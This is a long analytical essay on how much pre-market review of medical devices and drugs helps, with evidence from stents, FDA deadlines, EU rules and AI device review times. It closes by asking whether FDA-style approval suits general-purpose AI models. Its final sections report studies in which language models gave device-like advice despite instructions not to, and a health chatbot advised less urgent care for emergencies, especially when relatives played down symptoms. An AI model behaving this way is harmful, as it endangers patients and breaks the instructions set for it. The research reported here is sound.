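In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), the economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town asked how much testing would have been best for coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. Using monthly data on the stents that hospitals bought between 2004 and 2013, they found that European doctors had 39 to choose from on average, while American doctors had 11. Stents that reached both markets were available in Europe ten months earlier.

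American doctors had more published evidence on the stents they could use. Companies had published a trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents, compared with 20% of those sold only in Europe. The published trials averaged 1,313 patients for the FDA-approved stents and 280 for the Europe-only ones.

Grennan and Town tested whether the extra information was useful by watching what European doctors did while American trials were under way. A stent could be on sale in Germany, for example, while its maker was still testing it for the FDA. Hospitals' use of stents in such trials rose and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning which ones worked. Use of stents outside the trials showed neither pattern. This comparison works only if the quality of both groups was equally uncertain at launch. The stents in American trials were better on average, but the researchers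 found that their quality varied about as much as that of the rest. In TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a researcher on the Hwang study said that European clinicians seemed to be "understandably and justifiably waiting" for the American results.

Grennan and Town then built a model of the choice that a regulator faces. It measures how uncertain doctors are about a stent's quality by its variance, and treats each source of evidence as adding precision, which is one divided by the variance:

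remaining variance = 1 ÷ (precision of doctors' initial expectation + precision from European testing + extra months of trial × precision gained per month)

Each extra month of trial adds the same precision but reduces the remaining variance by less. After the European tests, precision in the model is about 28, and each further month adds about 1.75. The first six months raise it to about 38 and cut the remaining variance by more than a quarter, while six months added to a two-year trial cut it by only about an eighth. The table gives the resulting spread in quality (the square root of the variance) and the average loss per procedure when doctors misjudge the stent they choose.

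| Months of trial beyond European requirements | Remaining uncertainty about quality | Average loss per procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | $560 |
| 6 | 0.16 | $429 |
| 12 | 0.14 | $348 |
| 18 | 0.13 | $292 |
| 24 | 0.12 | $252 |
| 30 | 0.11 | $221 |

The first six months of trial save $131 per procedure, and the last six save $31. But patients wait longer for better stents, and each month of trial costs the company about $1.6 million, so some products never reach the market. In the model, the total benefit to patients and companies is greatest with 16 or 17 months of trial beyond the European requirements. The actual American delay averaged ten months for all stents and 17 months for drug-releasing stents, and it is statistically hard to distinguish from the best policy.

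If Europe had been on its own, it would have gained 4% to 6% in total benefit from testing this much. But European doctors were already learning from the American trials, which reduces the gain to between 1% and 3%. If the US had dropped its extra testing, Europe's benefit would have fallen by 6.4%. One country's strict review therefore helps patients elsewhere, an effect that a comparison of the two markets will tend to miss.

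Grennan and Town inferred the value from what doctors did, so the result depends on heart specialists reading trials and responding sensibly. They also didn't study safety rules, because both regions required basic safety evidence. Their model doesn't predict the effects of abolishing testing altogether, except that doctors would use far fewer stents if they knew so little about them.

Grennan and Town also use their model to estimate the value of monitoring after release. They estimate that European doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, since nobody systematically linked the stents hospitals used to patient outcomes. If ordinary use had been as informative as a trial, at no extra cost, regulators would have needed no trials beyond the European ones, and the total benefit would have been up to 18% higher. That is a best case, but the gain is much larger than any change in the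 length of trials could bring.

### Drugs approved against the clock

Drugs provide a second source of evidence, because a 1992 act of Congress sped up their reviews. It let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by a deadline. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

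In 2008, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the physicians Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for signs that the FDA rushed drug approvals to meet its deadlines. They found that the agency was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times. Drugs approved in those two months were more likely to have serious safety problems later, which the researchers defined as a withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label.

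The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed "four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the FDA's records had errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the first version, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline had a serious problem, compared with 3% of the others. The revised figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

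Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings could change the result. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but if only nine of the drugs approved near a deadline had really had a problem, chance could easily explain the difference. According to CTV News, the FDA's own analysis also found that companies withdrew these last-minute drugs somewhat more often than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

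The comparison may also reflect how difficult the cases were. A drug that the FDA approves well before the deadline is probably an easy case, so it would have fewer problems even if nobody had hurried. But drugs that missed the deadline also did better than those approved just before it, and the late drugs were presumably difficult cases too. That is hard to explain unless rushing had some effect. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed a follow-up study that Carpenter and others published in 2012, arguing in *Time Enough for Safety* that it left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained clear errors.

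Mary Olson (2008) found in *The Risk We Bear* that drugs with faster reviews later had more reports of serious reactions, including hospitalizations and deaths. These reports have the same weaknesses as the device reports, most importantly that they don't include how many people took each drug.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker reviews under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound on the harm, based on drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, was about 56,000 years. That figure leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, which Carpenter's team did count. For the total harm to equal the benefit, those drugs would have to do about 1.5 times as much damage as the withdrawn ones at the low end of the benefit estimate,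 and about 4.5 times as much at the high end.

The three findings are compatible. Faster reviews may have caused more harm from side effects and still saved more lives than they took. The 1992 law paid for more reviewers, with fees covering about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews by 2008, and it also set deadlines. A regulator could do either without the other. Extra staff can shorten the wait without reducing the time spent on each application, while a deadline with too few staff can force a decision before reviewers have finished. Carpenter's results are evidence against rushing decisions to meet deadlines, and Philipson's gains could mostly have come from extra staff.

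### Europe's stricter rules

Europe has since tightened its device rules, so in principle it offers the opposite test to Rogers's. Its old system, like 510(k), relied heavily on resemblance to earlier products. *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* cites a French Senate report that found 90% of the devices on the French market were approved by showing equivalence to another device.

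The EU adopted a new medical device regulation in 2017 that began to apply in 2021. Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues (2025), in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, list the main changes for the riskiest devices: clinical data, a unique identification number and a public summary of safety and performance. Older products must meet the new requirements too. This last rule caused most of the trouble, because thousands of products needed new certificates from a small number of notified bodies, and some makers withdrew older products instead of paying to certify them again. In 2023, fearing shortages, EU lawmakers gave makers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk.

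In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a further change that would simplify the rules, in part by ending the fixed five-year limit on how long certificates last. Europe may therefore loosen the regulation before all older products have come under it.

Nobody can yet say whether the stricter rules made patients safer. The public database that was supposed to collect the evidence was still not fully working in June 2024. Damkjær and colleagues reviewed 139 studies of device regulation and use, and only nine examined approval within the EU. They blame restricted access to data. Researchers had earlier asked the makers of 197 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain for their premarket evidence, and 2% supplied it, according to Kramer and colleagues.

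Better data would not fully solve the problem. The regulation covers every device in the EU, so no similar European products remain under the old rules to serve as a comparison group. The long transition also makes it unclear when the change took effect. If makers withdraw a tenth of their products, recalls will probably fall, but some patients will have lost a device that worked. A study would have to count recalls of the remaining products and also follow the patients who would have received the withdrawn ones.

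A more promising comparison would use the order in which products got their new certificates. If notified bodies handle similar products in an order that has little to do with risk, researchers could compare safety alerts for products already certified with alerts for those still waiting. Researchers would need certification dates and the number of devices in use, and the new database could supply at least the dates.

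### New products and old ones

These studies differ on how valuable review is, but they mostly show that it helps most when doctors can predict little about a new product, because they then learn more from testing it. Grennan and Town reran their model with different assumptions about how much the quality of new stents varies before testing. With half the variation, the best policy was no more than about one month of trial beyond the European requirements. With twice the variation, it was 18 or 19 months, and the gain in total benefit was 10% to 13% instead of 4% to 6%.

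Rogers's results for older devices point to the same conclusion. He plotted the change in safety after each reclassification against the age of the device type, counted from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission. On his fitted lines, moving a device type from Class III to Class II no longer reduced safety once the type was about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the age was about 63 years. The devices Hwang studied and the drugs Carpenter studied, for which lighter or hastier review appears to have done harm, were all new.

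The direction of Rogers's results is more reliable than the exact ages, because he had few Class III moves to fit a line to. When he measured safety by the number of serious events, instead of their share of all reports, the link with age was not statistically significant for either kind of move (P = 0.08 and 0.29). He estimates that over 80% of Class III device types have already passed 30 years. On age alone, those would include pacemakers, which surgeons first implanted in 1958. Fiedler doubts that the Class III results apply widely, because the devices the FDA moved down are very different from those it left in Class III.

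Most AI devices would fall far short of these ages. When HHS proposed in 2021 to exempt programs for triage and suspected cancer from 510(k), the two categories were three and four years old. Counting from the first relevant patent would add some years, but fewer than 60.

A category's age may also be less informative about software than about hospital beds. New beds mostly fail in the same ways as earlier ones, so experience with one maker's bed helps predict how another's will fail. Two programs that look for the same tumor can be trained on different data and miss it in different patients, so experience with one is a weaker guide to the other. The FDA's holds on radiology software from experienced makers support this.

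## How long review takes and what the wait costs

Review seems to help most with new kinds of product, which would include most AI programs. But patients go without a good program while its maker gathers evidence and the FDA reviews it. The FDA's review of an AI device usually takes four months to a year, with most devices at the short end.

### Review times for AI devices

Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, calculated review times for the 952 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in November 2024. Almarie and colleagues did the same for the 168 devices the agency authorized in 2024.

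| Route | Entries, 1995 to November 2024 | Median review | Middle half of reviews | Median in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 925 | 134 days | 87 to 210 days | 151 days |
| De Novo | 23 | 264 days | 149 to 364 days | 372 days |
| PMA | 4 | 349 days | 230 to 398 days | No devices |

The PMA figure covers only four devices and the 2024 De Novo figure only nine, so both are rough. Individual 510(k) reviews of AI devices took anywhere from seven to 722 days.

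Review takes about as long for AI devices as for other devices, or slightly longer. According to the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), the median review time for 510(k) submissions of all kinds received in fiscal year 2024 was between 101 and 158 days. For those received in fiscal year 2025, the average was 141 days. The FDA spent about 76 of those days working on the submission and nearly all the rest waiting for the maker to answer its questions. Faster work by FDA staff can therefore shorten only about half of the wait.

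Reviews have recently become a little slower. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, seven or eight days longer than a year earlier. The average PMA took nearly 599 days, up from about 402, although a few unusually slow cases account for much of that rise. The FDA had cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025 and was trying to hire more than 2,000 people. MedTech Dive also describes a draft agreement between the agency and the industry that would lower the goal for a 510(k) decision from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032. The FDA missed its equivalent goal for fiscal year 2024.

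### The time and money spent before filing

All these figures start from the day the FDA receives a submission, when a maker may already have spent years on the product. For the cost of the whole process, Rogers relies on a survey from 2010, when few AI devices existed. Makower, Meer and Denend asked executives at 204 US device companies how long they took to reach the market and how much they spent (*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, 2010).

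| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Filing to decision, by the FDA's count | 3 months | 9 months |
| First contact with the FDA to permission to sell | 31 months | 54 months |
| First contact with European regulators to permission to sell | 7 months | 11 months |
| Total spending from concept to permission to sell | $31 million | $94 million |
| Part of that spending linked to the FDA | $24 million | $75 million |

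The 31-month figure covers only 15 companies, which had talked to the FDA before filing, often about a clinical study. Among 510(k) companies more generally, the average time from first filing to clearance was 10 months, still three times the FDA's own figure. Makower and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the FDA restarting its count when a company withdraws a submission and files again.

The survey came from people with a stake in its findings. Makower ran a device company and was a partner in a venture capital firm, and trade groups for device makers and venture investors supported the work and recruited the participants. PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but not the method. Most of the companies were small and young, with a median of 33 employees. About one in five of the companies approached took part, and those with complaints had more reason to reply. In *FDA Slams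 Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (FDAnews, 2010), an FDA spokesman called the comparison with Europe "apples to oranges", saying that companies go to the FDA earlier in development.

Even if the survey's numbers are too high, they show where the time goes. Companies that needed the FDA's permission for a clinical trial took an average of nearly 14 months to get it, then 21 months to run the main trial. Faster FDA decisions after filing would not have shortened either stage. The $75 million also overstates the cost of regulation, because a careful company would have paid for some of that testing anyway.

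Most AI makers avoid the longest stage because few run a clinical trial and many test their programs on stored scans instead. They probably spend much less before filing than the companies in the 2010 survey did, but the FDA's public records begin at filing, so they don't show how much less.

### A break-even sum

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what patients lose by waiting and what harm the review prevents:

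benefit lost = chance the product is good × delay × users per year × benefit per user

harm avoided = chance the product is bad × share of bad products that review catches × users exposed before anyone notices × harm per user

If the product would have the same number of users each year whether it was good or bad, that number cancels out. The delay then has to be weighed against how long a bad product would stay in use.

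The benefit per user can rarely be estimated, because few AI devices have been tested on patient outcomes. Breast screening is one of the areas with the best evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI program decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the readers spot possible cancers.

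Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a negative result. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. That difference was not statistically significant, and the results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more.

These percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4. But the AI group had only 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women turn up in the following two years. If both groups started with the same number of cancers, about six in seven of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have grown until the next screening found them, and catching those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm,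 in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

Some signs suggest that the extra detection matters. The AI group had fewer large tumors between screenings (38 against 48) and fewer of the types that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59), although chance could explain either gap. But the trial tested screening accuracy, and its main outcome was cancers between screenings, not deaths. Earlier software gives reason for caution. Early studies suggested that the mammography programs the FDA approved in the early 2000s could raise detection by up to 20%, but *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that later research found no tangible benefit to women.

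Suppose a similar program would screen a million women a year and its review takes the median 134 days. All the figures in this example except the 134 days are invented. During the wait, about 367,000 women have their mammograms read without the program. Suppose also that the program has a 10% chance of being bad. A bad program would miss one cancer per 1,000 women that two radiologists would have found, which would lower the share of cancers found from 74% to about 59%. It would stay in use for two years before anyone noticed, and one in ten of the missed cancers would lead to a death. Without review, the expected number of deaths from a bad program is then 10% × 2 million × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 20.

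| What the extra detection achieves | Expected deaths from the wait | Share of bad programs review must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 of the extra cancers found saves a life | 48 | More than all of them |
| One in 50 saves a life | 10 | About half |
| Only the drop in cancers between screenings counts, and one in 10 of those saves a life | 7 | About a third |
| Extra detection saves no lives | 0 | Any share |

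The same four-month review could therefore lead to dozens of deaths or prevent up to 20, depending on how many of the extra cancers were dangerous. Even if none were, the wait would still delay a reduction in radiologists' workload. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier results from the same trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. In a hospital short of radiologists, the time saved could go to other patients.

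### The share that review catches

Suppose that finding 50 extra cancers saves one life. The wait for review would then lead to 10 deaths. Review would prevent 16 deaths if it catches 80% of bad programs and four if it catches 20%. No study has measured what share it catches.

The FDA does publish how many submissions it stops. Of the 3,867 510(k)s it accepted for review in fiscal year 2025, it had found 143 not substantially equivalent by the end of June 2026. Makers had withdrawn another 229, and the agency had deleted 157, which it does when a maker fails to respond. Together these make up about 14% of the total, but they could include all of the bad products or none of them. Some makers probably gave up because they ran out of money or couldn't supply a document. The count also leaves out products that improved because a reviewer asked for a better test.

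The share is currently a guess, but the FDA could measure it directly by giving reviewers some test submissions with known faults, much as security agencies send testers with fake weapons through airport checkpoints. This would take some of the reviewers' time.

Monitoring after release also affects the result. If a national registry revealed the bad program after six months instead of two years, the expected loss without review would fall from 20 deaths to five. Review would then cause more deaths than it prevented unless the extra detection saved almost nobody. Six months is optimistic for missed cancers, which can take two years to appear, but realistic for faults that users notice quickly, such as a jump in false alarms.

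By the same calculation, requiring the best evidence before any sale could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The Swedish researchers enrolled the first woman in April 2021 and published the full results in January 2026, which took almost 13 times as long as the median 510(k) review. If only the drop in cancers between screenings counts as a benefit, a wait that long would lead to about 90 deaths, while even a perfect review could prevent only 20. But nobody could have estimated the benefit without the trial, and what doctors learned from it will also help later programs. A regulator could get most of that knowledge with fewer deaths from delay by allowing limited sales while a trial continues. Interim results from the Swedish trial, on safety and workload, appeared in 2023.

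People have made the same argument about driverless cars. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, modelled the effects of allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they simulated, in some cases hundreds of thousands, because people went on dying in ordinary crashes during the wait. By June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. Crashes with any injury were 82% less common. These are the company's own comparisons, but they use crash reports that it must file with the federal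 government. Quartz (2026) cautions that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. By these measures, Waymo's cars would pass RAND's 90% standard for serious crashes and its 75% standard for injuries in general. The record therefore supports letting such cars onto the road, but it doesn't test RAND's claim that releasing cars only slightly safer than people would save more lives than waiting. Few records of medical AI both count how often it is used and compare its results with those of people.

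### Does review hold adoption back?

The break-even calculation assumes that a program starts helping patients as soon as the FDA clears it. Insurance claims suggest that many cleared programs reach very few patients. Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion US claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes created for AI. They found codes for 16 procedures, only four of which had more than 1,000 claims. A test that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan had 67,306 claims, and a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes had 15,097. Koios's breast program, whose clearance helped a heart program onto the market, had 552.

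In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that uses of billed AI software rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. Over the whole period, about one in 1,900 adults (8,272 of about 16 million) had a claim for it, and the heart test made up 75% of the uses.

Both studies count only the AI use that doctors bill for. Wu's group left out AI that shares a billing code with ordinary procedures, as much radiology software does, and Zhang's group warns that its codes miss software built into machines or installed on a hospital's own systems. Since about three-quarters of AI devices are for radiology, total use must be a good deal higher than billed use. The claims show that clearance alone doesn't bring wide use, but they don't measure how common AI is in hospitals.

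Payment often arrives long after clearance. The FDA authorized the first diabetic eye program in April 2018, and its billing code took effect in January 2021, a wait more than seven times as long as the median 510(k) review. The gap was about 15 months for a program that measures plaque in the heart's arteries and more than three years for one that analyzes liver scans. A code doesn't guarantee payment. Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, reports on a study of the 83,392 AI services that radiologists billed to Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, between 2018 and 2023. Medicare refused 52.6% of them overall and about 68% in 2023. The researchers couldn't tell why, so some of the refusals may have been for unsuitable patients or faulty paperwork.

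Medicare can take years to approve and pay for an AI device, according to Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced a bill to set up a regular Medicare payment system for these devices (AuntMinnie, *Senators introduce medical AI reimbursement bill*). *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* says that "financing remains the gatekeeper" for clinical adoption.

Payers sometimes demand evidence that the FDA did not. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* describes how Medicare can pay hospitals extra for a new technology, including up to $1,040 per patient for a program that detects strokes. To qualify, the technology must offer a "substantial clinical benefit". The FDA's 510(k) route has no such requirement, so for some products Medicare's decision is the stricter test. If the FDA reviewed less, payers and hospitals might well check more, in which case patients would get the product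 only a little sooner.

When no separate payment exists, a hospital has to buy the software from its own budget and recover the cost through saved time or extra patients, which favors rich hospitals. Wu's group found far more AI claims in high-income areas, metropolitan areas, and areas with academic medical centers. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* cites research showing that rural hospitals, and those in poorer areas, use less AI. This weakens Harrison.ai's argument that its exemption would help rural patients whose X-rays wait overnight for a reader. Quicker clearance would let the company offer its software to rural hospitals, but they would still need the money to buy it.

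However, claims data leave out the programs that no company developed because review would have cost too much. Rogers found that far more new products and firms appeared after the FDA moved device types to a lower class, so review does seem to limit what companies make. Its effect on cleared AI programs is harder to see. If a hospital won't buy a program until Medicare pays for it, and Medicare takes three years to decide, clearing the program four months earlier may not get it to patients any sooner.

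The four months matter more to a small company, which has to pay its staff while it waits. They would also matter more to patients if Medicare considered payment while the FDA was still reviewing the product. The two agencies could share evidence, and the total wait could fall by months without either lowering its standards.

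## Do the lessons apply to general-purpose models?

ChatGPT and its rivals reach patients without any of these waits. They run on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks their developers never specified, including answering questions about symptoms. Nobody needs a hospital contract or a Medicare billing code to use them. The FDA has authorized no device that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under its oversight.

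Several writers want governments to approve the most capable models before release, much as the FDA does with high-risk medical devices. How much the evidence from medical devices supports this proposal depends on how closely such models resemble those devices.

### Proposals for approval before release

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) was an early proposal for a federal agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer, argued that buyers can't judge such products for themselves, and that a failure in a power grid or a car could be unusually severe. He also expected lawsuits to work too slowly, because an algorithm may do harm rarely or over many years, and that harm is hard to trace to a person.

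His main evidence is the history of drugs. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous antifreeze without testing whether the mixture was toxic. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs before sale. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA held the application for a year because the company's claims didn't match even the results of its animal trials, and during that year the drug was found to cause birth defects.

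These cases support different kinds of friction. A basic toxicity test would have caught the 1937 poison. Delay was the main thing that protected Americans from thalidomide, and it worked because other countries were already using the drug. If every country had waited, nobody would have learned about the birth defects unless the company had run better tests in the meantime. Similarly, a pause before releasing an AI model protects people only if someone uses the time to test the model.

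*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applies the FDA's approach to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) urges serious consideration of approval rules for the most capable systems and recommends several steps for governments to take before they apply such rules.

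The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thinks the FDA's methods fit finished AI products better than the models underlying them. A regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use, but it may be impossible to list an underlying model's possible harms in advance. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for these models, and that developers should at least document their models and training data. It also warns of "check-box certification", in which companies complete the paperwork without making anything safer.

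Tutt anticipated part of this disagreement. He pointed out that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and feared that separate agencies would regulate it inconsistently and without enough expertise. That is a good reason to pool expertise, but the tests that protected patients from bad devices each examined a particular use. The FDA could demand a useful study of EchoGo Pro, the heart program cleared by comparison with a breast program, because it knew which patients and doctors the study had to include.

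*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what FDA-style rules need to work. Carpenter, a historian of the FDA's power over drug makers, defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The veto gives companies a reason to test well, and companies that expect to bring many products to the same regulator have a further reason to behave well. This second incentive should apply to AI developers, who release new models often.

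Other conditions are harder to meet. The regulator has to know what counts as a new product, who is making one, which tests reveal its risks and whether the maker ran them. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. They don't rule out approval. FDA review of drugs took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, and they expect lighter rules for AI to yield lessons too. They concede that relying on such lessons is a poor plan if the first serious failure is hard to recover from.

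The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether society needs so much new friction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because it is hard to foresee everything that can go wrong in use. They also oppose licensing powerful models because they think it would concentrate AI in a few companies. One of their examples, Epic's sepsis model, fits poorly with their claim about slow adoption, since hundreds of hospitals adopted it before Michigan published its test. The insurance claims for AI software fit it better, since they show very little use. But in all these cases a hospital decides whether to adopt a product, whereas a patient decides alone, in a few seconds, whether to use a chatbot.

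### How far the comparison holds

The table sets out seven features that affect how much a review before release can achieve.

| Feature | Medical devices | General-purpose models | Case for review before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The maker states it | Users find their own | Weaker for the model, stronger for products built on it |
| Stability | Significant changes need a new submission | New versions within weeks or months | Weaker for long reviews |
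| Measurable harm | Falls mostly on patients | Can fall on people who never used the model | Weaker |
| Reversibility | Easy for software, hard for implants | Easy for hosted models, impossible for published ones | Stronger for published models |
| Liability | Courts have ruled on many cases | Largely unsettled | Stronger |
| Rare, severe harm | Trials usually miss it | Trials miss it, and millions may meet it at once | Weaker for trials, stronger for staged release |
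| Novelty | Many types are decades old | New abilities with each generation | Stronger |

Developers of general-purpose models try to limit their intended use by telling people not to rely on them for clinical decisions. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly relies on them anyway. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular language models to stay within the FDA's rules for advice that doesn't need review, but the models readily produced device-like advice across a range of scenarios.

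No reviewer could test a model for everything people might ask it to do. Holding back the whole model over a medical fault would also delay it for programmers and translators. These are reasons to review products sold for a specific purpose, such as a health chatbot, rather than the model underneath.

Frequent new versions make a long review impractical. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A 134-day review, which is typical for an AI device, would have finished long after the first model was out of date. Carpenter and Ezell add that other companies can change a model's risks by training it further or building software around it, so it is hard to say when a new product exists. But frequent change is also a reason to test every version, and a developer can run a fixed set of test cases automatically in far less time than a trial takes.

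Harm is easiest to measure when it falls on a product's users and is of a kind researchers know to look for. Drug reviewers know to check for liver damage and have good statistics on it. A general-purpose model may also hurt people who never used it, such as the victims of a fraud it helped someone commit, and may cause harms nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this last problem with the stress tests that American regulators ran on financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. These problems weaken the case for a general safety review, but not for a review of medical advice, since doctors can grade each answer.

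A company that hosts a model on its own servers can return every user to an older version, often within hours. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can keep a copy and run it, and no one can recall those copies. In this respect a published model is worse than a faulty hip implant, which a surgeon can at least remove. A check before release therefore matters much more for published weights, although it is also harder to enforce.

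Liability could partly replace review, as Rogers concluded about older devices made by large firms, but it is unclear who would pay for a chatbot's mistake. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups of healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The largest developers could afford damages, but a patient would have to prove that a conversation caused an injury, and a small firm that adapted a published model might be unable to pay. Review is more useful while liability remains unsettled.

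Trials help least with rare harms. Suppose a chatbot's advice leads to one death per million users. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate would take a test with three million users and no deaths from the advice. If the developer released the chatbot to 100 million people at once, about 100 would die from its advice. If it started with a million, the expected number would be one, but counting deaths wouldn't reveal it, because about 9,000 in every million Americans die each year anyway. Someone would have to read the conversations that preceded a sample of deaths or emergencies. That is possible in principle, because the company that hosts a chatbot can record what it told each user. Few device makers can keep comparable records.

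Other severe harms depend on what a model can do. If a model could guide someone through making a dangerous virus, experts could discover this before release by trying to get it to do so. For such dangers, a short check by skilled testers is more valuable than a long trial with ordinary users.

The strongest reason to review general-purpose models is their novelty, since the studies of stents and reclassified devices suggest that testing is most useful for unfamiliar products. An agent, which carries out a series of steps on its own, can do things that last year's chatbot could not, so experience with the chatbot is a limited guide to the agent.

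### Chatbots that give medical advice

Health chatbots combine features of general-purpose models and medical devices, and researchers have begun to measure their benefits and harms. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and millions of people have used it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 patient cases written by clinicians. The researchers varied details such as the patient's sex and race, which produced 960 responses.

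The system recognized classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses to emergencies. For instance, it told patients with signs of imminent respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds that its recommendation would shift were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of those shifts were towards less urgent care.

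The clinicians wrote these cases to be difficult, so the 52% doesn't measure how often real users get bad advice. But a small test would probably have found the weakness. If the system handles 48% of such emergencies correctly, it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten independent ones right. No regulator required a test like this, although it would have taken a few doctors a few days.

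Studies of narrower products report fewer errors. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews programs that advise patients how urgently they need care. It finds that 2% to 17.2% of assessments were not urgent enough. These rates cover all patients, most of whom were not emergencies, so they aren't directly comparable with the 52%. No study reported a serious adverse event attributed to the AI, but the studies at the two ends of the 2% to 17.2% range covered 581 and 877 assessments, so they could easily have missed a rare one.

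*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries, including India and Nigeria, where clinicians are scarce and a chatbot is more likely to replace a doctor than to supplement one. The researchers rated 8% to 12% of answers to general health questions as high-risk, compared with 33% to 48% of answers to questions about symptoms or managing a condition. At a rate of 33%, someone who asked two such questions would have a 55% chance of getting at least one high-risk answer. In every country, more than half of the users had received one.

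The high-risk rating describes the answer, not whether anyone was injured, and many users may have ignored the advice or asked someone else. In all four countries, the share of high-risk answers rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may bring harder questions to newer models, which would explain some of the rise. Still, the result is a reason to check each new version rather than assume its advice is safer.

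There is some evidence of benefit too. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the guided conversations more comprehensive and about as safe, and their users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether people do better with one than without.

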